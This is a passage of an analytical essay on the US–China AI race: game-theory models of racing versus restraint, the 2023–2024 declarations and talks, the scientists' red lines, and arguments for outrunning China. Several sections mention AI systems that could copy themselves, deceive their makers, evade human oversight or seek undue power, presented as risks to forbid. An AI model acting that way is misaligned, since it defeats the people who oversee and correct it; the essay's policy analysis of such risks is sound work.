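These are good reasons to think that winning is worth less than it seems. In the worked example, reducing the value of winning from 10 to 8 lowers the threshold from 13.3 to 7.1 percent. But Katzke and Futerman go too far when they suggest that any non-negligible danger makes both sides prefer restraint. A danger of 10 percent is not negligible, yet with the original numbers it still produces a prisoner's dilemma.

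They give their own scenario in which a state would rationally race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10 percent.

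More generally, Katzke and Futerman argue that verification can be imperfect, because a state needs only enough confidence that its rival is complying, and the greater the benefit of mutual restraint, the less confidence it needs. In the worked example, with r equal to q, a state facing a danger of 15 percent should hold back only if it is at least 89 percent sure that its rival will. At 20 percent it needs to be 67 percent sure, and at 30 percent only 41 percent. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for its restrained rival (the table makes sense only if one reads the column player's payoff first). With those payoffs, 11 percent confidence would be enough. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, so "far from perfect" verification could mean anything from a loose arrangement to a very strict one.

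### How bad would loss of control have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) fix the danger of a race at 15 percent and ask how bad a government must think losing control would be before it prefers a pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that pauses becomes slower but completely safe. They measure the harm from losing control, C, in multiples of the value of winning safely.

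If its rival pauses, a state also pauses when C is at least W(1 − exp(−B))L/(1 − s) − 1. If its rival races, the state still pauses when C is at least sW(exp(B) − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1. Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and L is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A racer's safety level, s, is 0.85, and B is (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

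For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1), these formulas give thresholds of 1.6 for joining a pause and 8.9 for pausing alone. A government that thinks loss of control would be twice as bad as victory would be good will therefore join a pause but not pause alone. The gap between temptation and fear is much wider here than in the worked example. More uncertainty narrows the gap. At σ = 0.2 the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure a sprint would succeed has less reason to sprint.

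Roussel and colleagues call the region below both thresholds Preemption, the region between them Trust, and the region above them Safe Harmony. Unequal states can also end up in a fourth region, Subversion, where the leader pauses and the state behind races. If the leader would win 95 percent of even contests and σ is 0.1, it pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races unless it puts C above 3.9. This is a problem for the idea that a country with a long lead can simply use some of it to work on safety.

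Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume, because experts, voters and governments have become more worried since 2023. Their model appears in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The formulas are valid regardless of these affiliations. The claim about rising concern is weaker, because they cite opinion polls of Americans, and a pause depends just as much on what leaders in Beijing believe.

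### When safety research backfires

Hinton hopes that states will at least share ways of making AI safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give a reason for caution about this hope in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time, and each decides in every period whether to wait or deploy it. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and defeat lowers the loser's by e, which is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

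When the technology becomes safer, each deployment carries less risk, but states also become more willing to deploy. In one numerical example, with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, both states always use the most powerful version if it carries less than a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 percent, the leader waits as well. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

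In the worked example, cutting q from 20 to 10 percent also moves the two states from an assurance problem, in which they could agree on restraint, to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and run a risk of at least 10 percent. The problem arises from partial progress, since cutting q close to zero would solve it. This doesn't mean that researchers should keep safety methods secret. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high, states may be deploying their riskiest technology anyway, in which case any safety improvement helps.

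They also find that a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. If enmity is high and the weaker state's technology is good enough to give it some chance of winning, that state will take more risks while it is behind and become more careful if it catches up. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up instead. Keeping a hostile rival slightly behind may therefore be the worst option.

A shared danger even gives the leader one new reason to hurry, because winning ends the race before its rival can cause a disaster. That reason disappears if a disaster hurts only the state responsible, but the main results still hold, so competition alone is enough to make states reckless. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a whole population of AI developers, and there too the risk falls only on those who skip precautions. Such models may suit faulty products, but they leave out the harm that loss of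 control would do to everyone else.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain that might avoid these problems. The lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries with it. Under the right conditions the deal needs no outside enforcement, because each side loses something it wants if the deal collapses.

### What rivals can see

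In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) revisit the finding that information is dangerous. In the Armstrong model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager instead vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. States that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Greater openness between Washington and Beijing would therefore probably lower the danger if AI brings gradual advantages, but might raise it if a lead of a few months decides the race.

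*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two rival firms that watch each other over time. Development raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If each learns this too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

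In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and with high trust two rational firms almost never race forever. At moderate trust, faster detection does not always help, because it makes waiting for the other firm to stop first less risky. The temptation to wait goes away only when detection is very fast.

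In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard summarises the danger of a race. When it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable but lasting restraint is not. Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable. Above (1 − g)α, firms can still keep pace with safety research, but racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium.

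In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. That gain of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader give up a safe interval and keep racing. If g, the rate of safety research, is 0.9 instead, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard restrains both firms. This doesn't contradict Stafford and colleagues, because faster safety research here shortens the wait until the next step is safe without reducing the penalty for running ahead.

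Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and release them only after a delay, as AI companies do. When the hazard is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rivals react. When the hazard is high, restraint can last no matter how long the delay is.

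RAND researchers have also published two studies of the race to AGI. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, compares states' strategies when investment brings some benefits along the way and when states differ in their beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a series of games and finally adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

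### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single player. This assumption fits neither country very well, but it fits China better than the United States, where several companies compete with each other as well as with Chinese ones. In the Armstrong model, with e = 1 and μ = 2, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from at most 42 percent to at least 60 percent.

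Leaders also have interests of their own. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years, so it may prefer a policy that brings quick results to one that is better for the country in the long run. An opponent can accuse a president of losing to China well before anyone can credit him with preventing a catastrophe. In the worked example, the payoff for mutual restraint could be 6 for the country but much less for the leader who has to agree to it.

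Modeling the race as a single choice between racing and restraint is also unrealistic. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with each other for decades, and each could respond to what the other had done. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can restrain firms if restraint is worth more than racing to both of them. States can also start with a small step and see whether the other side matches it. But most of the models end when somebody wins. In reality, the loser could still build its own system with fewer precautions, which would make the winner's care much less valuable.

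Finally, nobody has measured the payoffs or the danger. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent covers thirty years rather than a single race, and if one used it for q, the range would span the 13.3 percent threshold. Other researchers' estimates vary even more. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. The rest thought it less likely, and a government that accepted their estimates could conclude that it was in a prisoner's dilemma.

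## 2023 and 2024: the first declarations and the first US–China talks

In the models, both rivals know about the danger they share. In early 2023 scientists were still trying to convince governments that it existed. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton, fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence.

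The signatories asserted only a common harm and didn't ask anyone to slow down, so Altman and Hassabis could sign while their companies raced each other. They compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which pose different political problems. No government gains from a pandemic, but several keep nuclear weapons because they believe they gain from them, and powerful AI is more like nuclear weapons in this respect.

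### The Security Council debate, July 2023

Seven weeks later, on 18 July, Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on AI. Yi Zeng, a Chinese scientist, told the members that AI could cause human extinction in the near term as well as the long term, because nobody had found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses (UN Security Council, verbatim record of the *9381st meeting*, 2023). He added that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades.

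Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, talked about control of AI but did not mention extinction. He wanted rules to keep AI "from running away from us like a wild horse". He said that countries must prevent risks beyond human control, and that people must be able to press a "pause button" at critical moments. (MIRI quotes the Chinese mission's English version, which has "stop button".) He also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing risky technologies that might have serious consequences.

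In the same speech, Zhang attacked "certain developed countries" that build "exclusive small clubs" and obstruct the technological development of others. He evidently meant the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China the previous October. He also wanted each country to set up AI governance that fits its own national conditions. That is hard to reconcile with an international guarantee that nobody loses control of AI, because the guarantee would fail if even one country's rules were too weak.

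The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, warned about disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses, but did not mention loss of control. He said that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people", and invited every country to endorse an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which China has not joined.

Zhang's words show that Chinese diplomats had permission to discuss loss of control, but they are poor evidence of how seriously Xi Jinping took the danger. A speech at the UN does not bind a government, and a country that is behind in a race has a reason to sound frightened. On their own, the two speeches would suggest that Beijing feared loss of control and Washington did not, which is the reverse of Chan's account of Chinese leaders.

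Other members disagreed about whether the Council should deal with AI. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Brazil's ambassador thought it premature to treat a mainly civilian technology as a security issue and preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed proposals for a new UN body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he pointed out that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace.

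### Bletchley: the dispute over inviting China

The British government had meanwhile announced a summit on the safety of frontier AI, and its plan to invite China started an argument within the governing Conservative Party. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. The week before, Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, had told the Daily Mail that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". Both remarks appear in HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*.

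Liz Truss, prime minister in 2022, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. According to The Independent, she argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control, which is a point about common belief, and that "no reasonable person" expects China to keep to anything it agrees at such a summit, which is a point about assurance.

The government's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, answered with an almost pure version of the same-boat argument. "This is about ensuring the safety of our species," he said, according to City AM's *UK minister*. He added that the summit would not cover advances in the technology itself, which Britain would share only with allies. Berry assumed that governments can discuss safety without discussing capability. They could do so at Bletchley because the discussion stayed general, but it would be much harder for engineers comparing how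 they test a particular model.

### What the countries signed

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration. The United States and China both signed, as did India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria, but Russia was not among the signatories. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and it names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It also acknowledges the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It doesn't use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", or estimate how likely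 a catastrophe is. But the US and China both endorsed its claim that AI could do catastrophic harm without anyone intending it, which is the premise of the same-boat argument.

The declaration does not bind its signatories to any specific action. The countries "resolve" to cooperate to identify and understand the risks "and as appropriate act". They promise to build their own policies, and recognise that these may differ with national circumstances and laws. They encourage developers to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities, in whatever way suits the context. The text sets no limits on models and includes no reporting duties, inspections or penalties. Truss's second objection would have been a good one against a treaty, but the promises in this declaration are so loose that China could hardly break them.

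In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, given on the second day, Sunak (2023) said that events had proved wrong both the critics who opposed inviting China and those who thought China would never sign anything. He called the declaration the first international statement about the nature of AI's risks.

The most durable result was probably the International AI Safety Report. The countries agreed to nominate experts to a panel, chaired by Bengio and inspired by the UN's climate panel, whose assessment of the state of AI science became the report. Chinese specialists use it. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited it in an essay arguing that managing the risks of general-purpose AI is a global problem (summarised in the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously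 optimistic*). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, uses the report's categories of risk to propose an agenda for official talks. This is modest progress towards common belief, because experts in both countries can at least argue from the same document.

### The second day, without China's name

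On 2 November, a smaller group at the summit backed a practical plan for governments and developers to work together on testing new models before release. The group consisted of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Amazon Web Services and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among the countries, but not China.

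China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, was in fact there. His ministry told journalists so the next day, although Britain had left him out of the published list, the handshakes and the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* gives several possible reasons for the omission. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions for "like-minded" countries. Wu was also junior to the other participants, and China had not backed the testing plan. The ministry declined to say why, so it remains unclear how far China refused to join and how far its hosts preferred it not to. The outcome suited both sides, since China avoided foreign tests of its companies' models and the allies did not have to discuss testing with it.

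Wu had made China's priorities fairly clear on the first day, when he shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. He defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Two weeks earlier Raimondo's department had tightened the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported two opposing views of the summit. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, thought cooperation unlikely because the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI. He added that American diplomats often complain that China treats common problems, such as climate change and space debris, as secondary to its wider rivalry with Washington. Robert Trager, whose work with Stafford on bargains between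 rivals was discussed earlier, disagreed. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without having good relations.

Trager's example shows that enemies can pursue a common interest. But that treaty mainly stopped other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It didn't limit the two superpowers' own arsenals, though it included a general promise to negotiate. It is therefore a better precedent for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists than for a slowdown by the two leading countries.

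### Seoul and the General Assembly, 2024

South Korea and Britain held the next summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024, before France hosted the Paris summit in February 2025. China again took only a limited part. It did not join the ten countries and the European Union that issued the leaders' declaration. Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meeting on the second day but did not sign its statement.

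That statement was more specific than the Bletchley text. The ministers said that a model might pose severe risks if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also agreed to work on thresholds for judging when such risks become severe. Sixteen companies went further. They voluntarily promised to set and publish their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. One of them was the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, which had therefore made a more demanding promise on this subject than the Chinese government.

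At the UN, the United States and China each sponsored a resolution on AI and supported the other's. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted the American resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, without a vote. China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. The Chinese text also called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, an indirect objection to export controls. Neither resolution is legally binding, and both cover only civilian uses of AI.

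In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China had already supported talks on an international institution for AI within the UN, as MIRI notes. The UN suits Beijing because China has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly, whereas Washington can choose the members of a smaller group. The Soviet government had lacked such friends in the 1940s, when Vyshinsky complained about American-dominated votes. China and the United States therefore had no agreed subject for talks, and they also disagreed about where to hold them.

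### From Woodside to Geneva

President Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They agreed that government experts from both countries should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). They announced no agenda, and the meeting took six months to arrange.

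The first US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to a translation of the Chinese account by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

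The Americans sent specialists in technology and national security, while the Chinese team was led by a diplomat responsible for relations with America. Because of that choice, Geopolitechs suggested that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of the US–China relationship and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety.

The two governments published separate accounts the next day. The Americans said that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy, and that they had raised concerns about its misuse, "including by the PRC". Their spokesperson did not explain what misuse she meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The Chinese said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that they had protested against American "restrictions and repression" (CGTN's translation, in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue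 on AI*, 2024). Both acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities.

Neither government's account mentions loss of control. The officials may have discussed it, but each government chose to tell the public about the other's bad behaviour. On surveillance, disinformation and chip restrictions, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two governments are very unlikely to find a common interest there.

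There was no joint statement because neither side had prepared one. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) mentions months of preparation but says observers had expected no concrete decisions. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. Both descriptions can be true if the two sides spent those months arranging the meeting rather than agreeing on its purpose.

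### Why there was no second round

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* blames the structure of the two governments. The officials in Geneva had access to their leaders, but they could not test frontier models and had no authority over the companies that build them. The people who could test models had little political power. On this account, the talks depended on a few officials, and no institution was left to continue them when the Trump administration replaced the American officials in January 2025.

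This convincingly explains why the channel was fragile. China had no national AI safety institute until February 2025, so American model testers would have had no obvious counterpart. But the explanation doesn't show why the administration that arranged the first round didn't arrange another in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and the change of president.

Politics seems to have mattered more in those months. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship, and pointed to China's protest about restrictions. Arms control talks were already in trouble. China had not replied substantively to three American proposals for reducing nuclear risks and had declined to schedule another meeting (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*).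 In July, China suspended the arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

In September 2026, Xiao wrote that the two leading AI powers had not held an official conversation about AI for more than two years. In the race models, learning about a rival can sometimes increase the risk. The Geneva talks did not test this, because the two governments seem to have learned little new about each other.

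### The Lima promise on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi nevertheless reached one agreement about AI. At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently. According to Asia Society, the nuclear agreement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026.

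The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing this promise. The talks may have helped, but neither government's account of them mentions nuclear weapons, and the idea was older. Guterres and Yi Zeng had both proposed it in the Security Council debate of July 2023. The United States had committed in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made similar statements. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. So in Lima, China accepted in general terms what the United States had already promised on its own.

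The promise was easy to make because a leader gives up nothing he wants by keeping it. Presidents and party leaders guard their authority over nuclear weapons more closely than almost any other power. Kennedy bought locks for American warheads for the same reason, and he would have wanted them whatever Moscow did. The two states were in what Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony, where each would hold back even if the other did not, so neither needed much assurance that the other would comply.

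The promise also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warning systems, intelligence analysis and communications on which that decision depends. A president with ten minutes to decide may simply accept the software's assessment, and doing so would not break the promise. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in the supporting systems unrealistic. He would rather add detailed rules on risk and control, and persuade Russia, Britain and France to join, according to aisafetychina.

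The promise may not always be easy to keep. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one, known as Perimeter, although accounts differ on how much it left to machines. The temptation is greatest for the country with fewer weapons and less warning. China had about 500 warheads at the start of 2024, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile, according to estimates that RSIS cites, though China's arsenal had grown from 350 in 2021.

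Neither side can reliably check whether the other is complying. Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a program would give the order to fire. To find that out, an inspector would have to examine the software and procedures of the country's most secret network, and would learn how to disable it in the process. Governments can look for indirect evidence in published doctrine, military exercises, intercepted messages and defectors' accounts, but that evidence may arrive very late, as it did with Soviet biological weapons.

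The ban on those weapons failed because the Soviet leadership wanted them. The Lima promise is less likely to be broken, since neither leader seems to have anything to gain by secretly handing the launch decision to a machine, at least while he is confident that his forces can survive a first strike. That also makes it weak evidence that the two countries could agree to limit frontier AI, a technology they both want. The promise addresses accidental nuclear war rather than the loss of control that Hinton describes, although keeping software away from the launch order would remove one way for a runaway system to do harm.

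### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists from the two countries agreed on far more than their governments did. Since 2023 they have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series, meaning the participants are experts or former officials who do not speak for their governments. Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first meeting with two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. It took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit.

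The participants at Ditchley wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability. They also proposed red lines that, if crossed, would force a developer to shut down the system and all its copies immediately. And they asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

In Beijing in March 2024 they specified five red lines. No AI system should:

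- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval
- take action to gain undue power and influence
- help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
- cause its makers to misjudge whether it might cross any of the other lines

Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, both signed this statement. At a third meeting, in Venice that September, the scientists turned to enforcement and proposed agreements between countries on preparing for AI emergencies, a requirement that developers demonstrate their models are safe, and independent research on verification. The series met again in Shanghai in July 2025, with Hinton present. In 2026, Xiao still named it as a place where experts discuss such questions.

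Very little of what the scientists proposed appears in official texts. The Bletchley signatories did not adopt registration, red lines or the one-third rule. The Seoul ministers came closest, because their warning about deception and self-copying matches two of the Beijing red lines from ten weeks earlier. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, since AI companies and researchers outside the Dialogues had already been testing for the same behaviour. China also did not sign the ministers' statement. The Lima promise concerns a danger that the five red lines do not cover, and no agreement between the US and China in those two years contained any of the scientists' limits on AI models.

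It is also hard to know how freely the Chinese participants spoke. In October 2023, Yao and other Chinese academics joined Western colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel told Henshall he wouldn't be surprised if they had cleared it with officials first. If so, the government may have been worried, or may only have seen some advantage in the discussion. The same uncertainty applies to the Dialogues, though official approval would make them more useful as a channel, because a government that lets its scientists sign is at least curious about the reaction.

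David Edelman, a former American official, has taken part in a separate dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have run for about seven years. He told Brookings that officials lack time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore where policies might overlap. Governments can do this safely because they have "total deniability" about the results. This deniability also makes the talks' influence hard to trace, since a government can adopt an idea from them without saying where it came from.

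## From 2024: the case for outrunning China, and its critics

While Hinton and his Chinese colleagues were drafting red lines for AI, others who took the danger seriously argued instead that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence first, because only a country with a comfortable lead would have time to be careful. Officials in Washington soon adopted the goal of winning the race, but they mostly left out the argument that a lead would allow more care.

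### Situational Awareness, June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays predicting that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, makes the case for racing.

Aschenbrenner starts with military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects superintelligence to do a century of military research in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Such a lead might defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could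 find submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

He also thinks China could catch up. It can make adequate chips, and in the decade before he wrote, it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the algorithms it lacks, or the finished models, from American labs that guard them badly. A dictator who controlled superintelligence could replace his soldiers and police with perfectly obedient machines, and nobody could overthrow him.

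Aschenbrenner acknowledges the shared danger. He expects that controlling superhuman AI will be hard enough that the leader may have to slow down, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical moment or by devoting much of its computing power to alignment. He thinks the United States could do this with a two-year lead, but that with only two months it would have "no margin at all for safety" and would race ahead for fear of China.

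He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that understands AI well enough to fear it will also understand that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. If he is right, the same-boat argument has a serious problem, because states would come to believe in the danger and the prize together. In the worked example, a more valuable prize kept states racing at higher levels of danger.

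Aschenbrenner adds that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more gained a state little. A state that broke an AI treaty by starting a crash programme might gain a decisive advantage. This argument depends on the assumption that a few months would decide the contest. If AI's military advantages arrive gradually, cheating gains a state less and the other side has time to respond.

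His alternative is to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Baruch proposed much the same sequence in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. Aschenbrenner can reply that Stalin could still build his own bomb, whereas China would have no way left to win. But China would then have to rely on an American promise alone, and its best chance to attack would come just before it lost. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this second problem, writing that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

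Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. This gives him a reason to want people to believe it, but doesn't make it false. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a more fundamental objection, that stories like his help create the dangerous rivalry they claim to describe. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that the great powers failed to eliminate existential threats in the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national defence rather than as dangers to humanity.

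### Amodei's coalition of democracies, October 2024

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to stop competing. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

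Amodei accepts that AI is dangerous, and told a Senate committee in 2023 that a sufficiently powerful system might threaten humanity as a whole (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). But his case for the entente is about authoritarian rule and doesn't depend on the risk of losing control of AI.

Amodei's plan is less attractive to Beijing than Aschenbrenner's, which would leave the Communist Party in charge of China. Amodei hopes that democracies will use AI to get uncensored information into autocracies in ways their governments cannot block, and that this will weaken those governments. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that losing the race would end their rule. Leaders who fear that are unlikely to stop first, so the entente makes it harder to persuade China to slow down.

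Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that it goes against American security interests whatever one thinks of China. It certainly does if nobody learns to control superintelligence in time, because the coalition would have rushed to build something that destroyed its own members too.

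Amodei has since added conditions. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder. By September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI, November 2024

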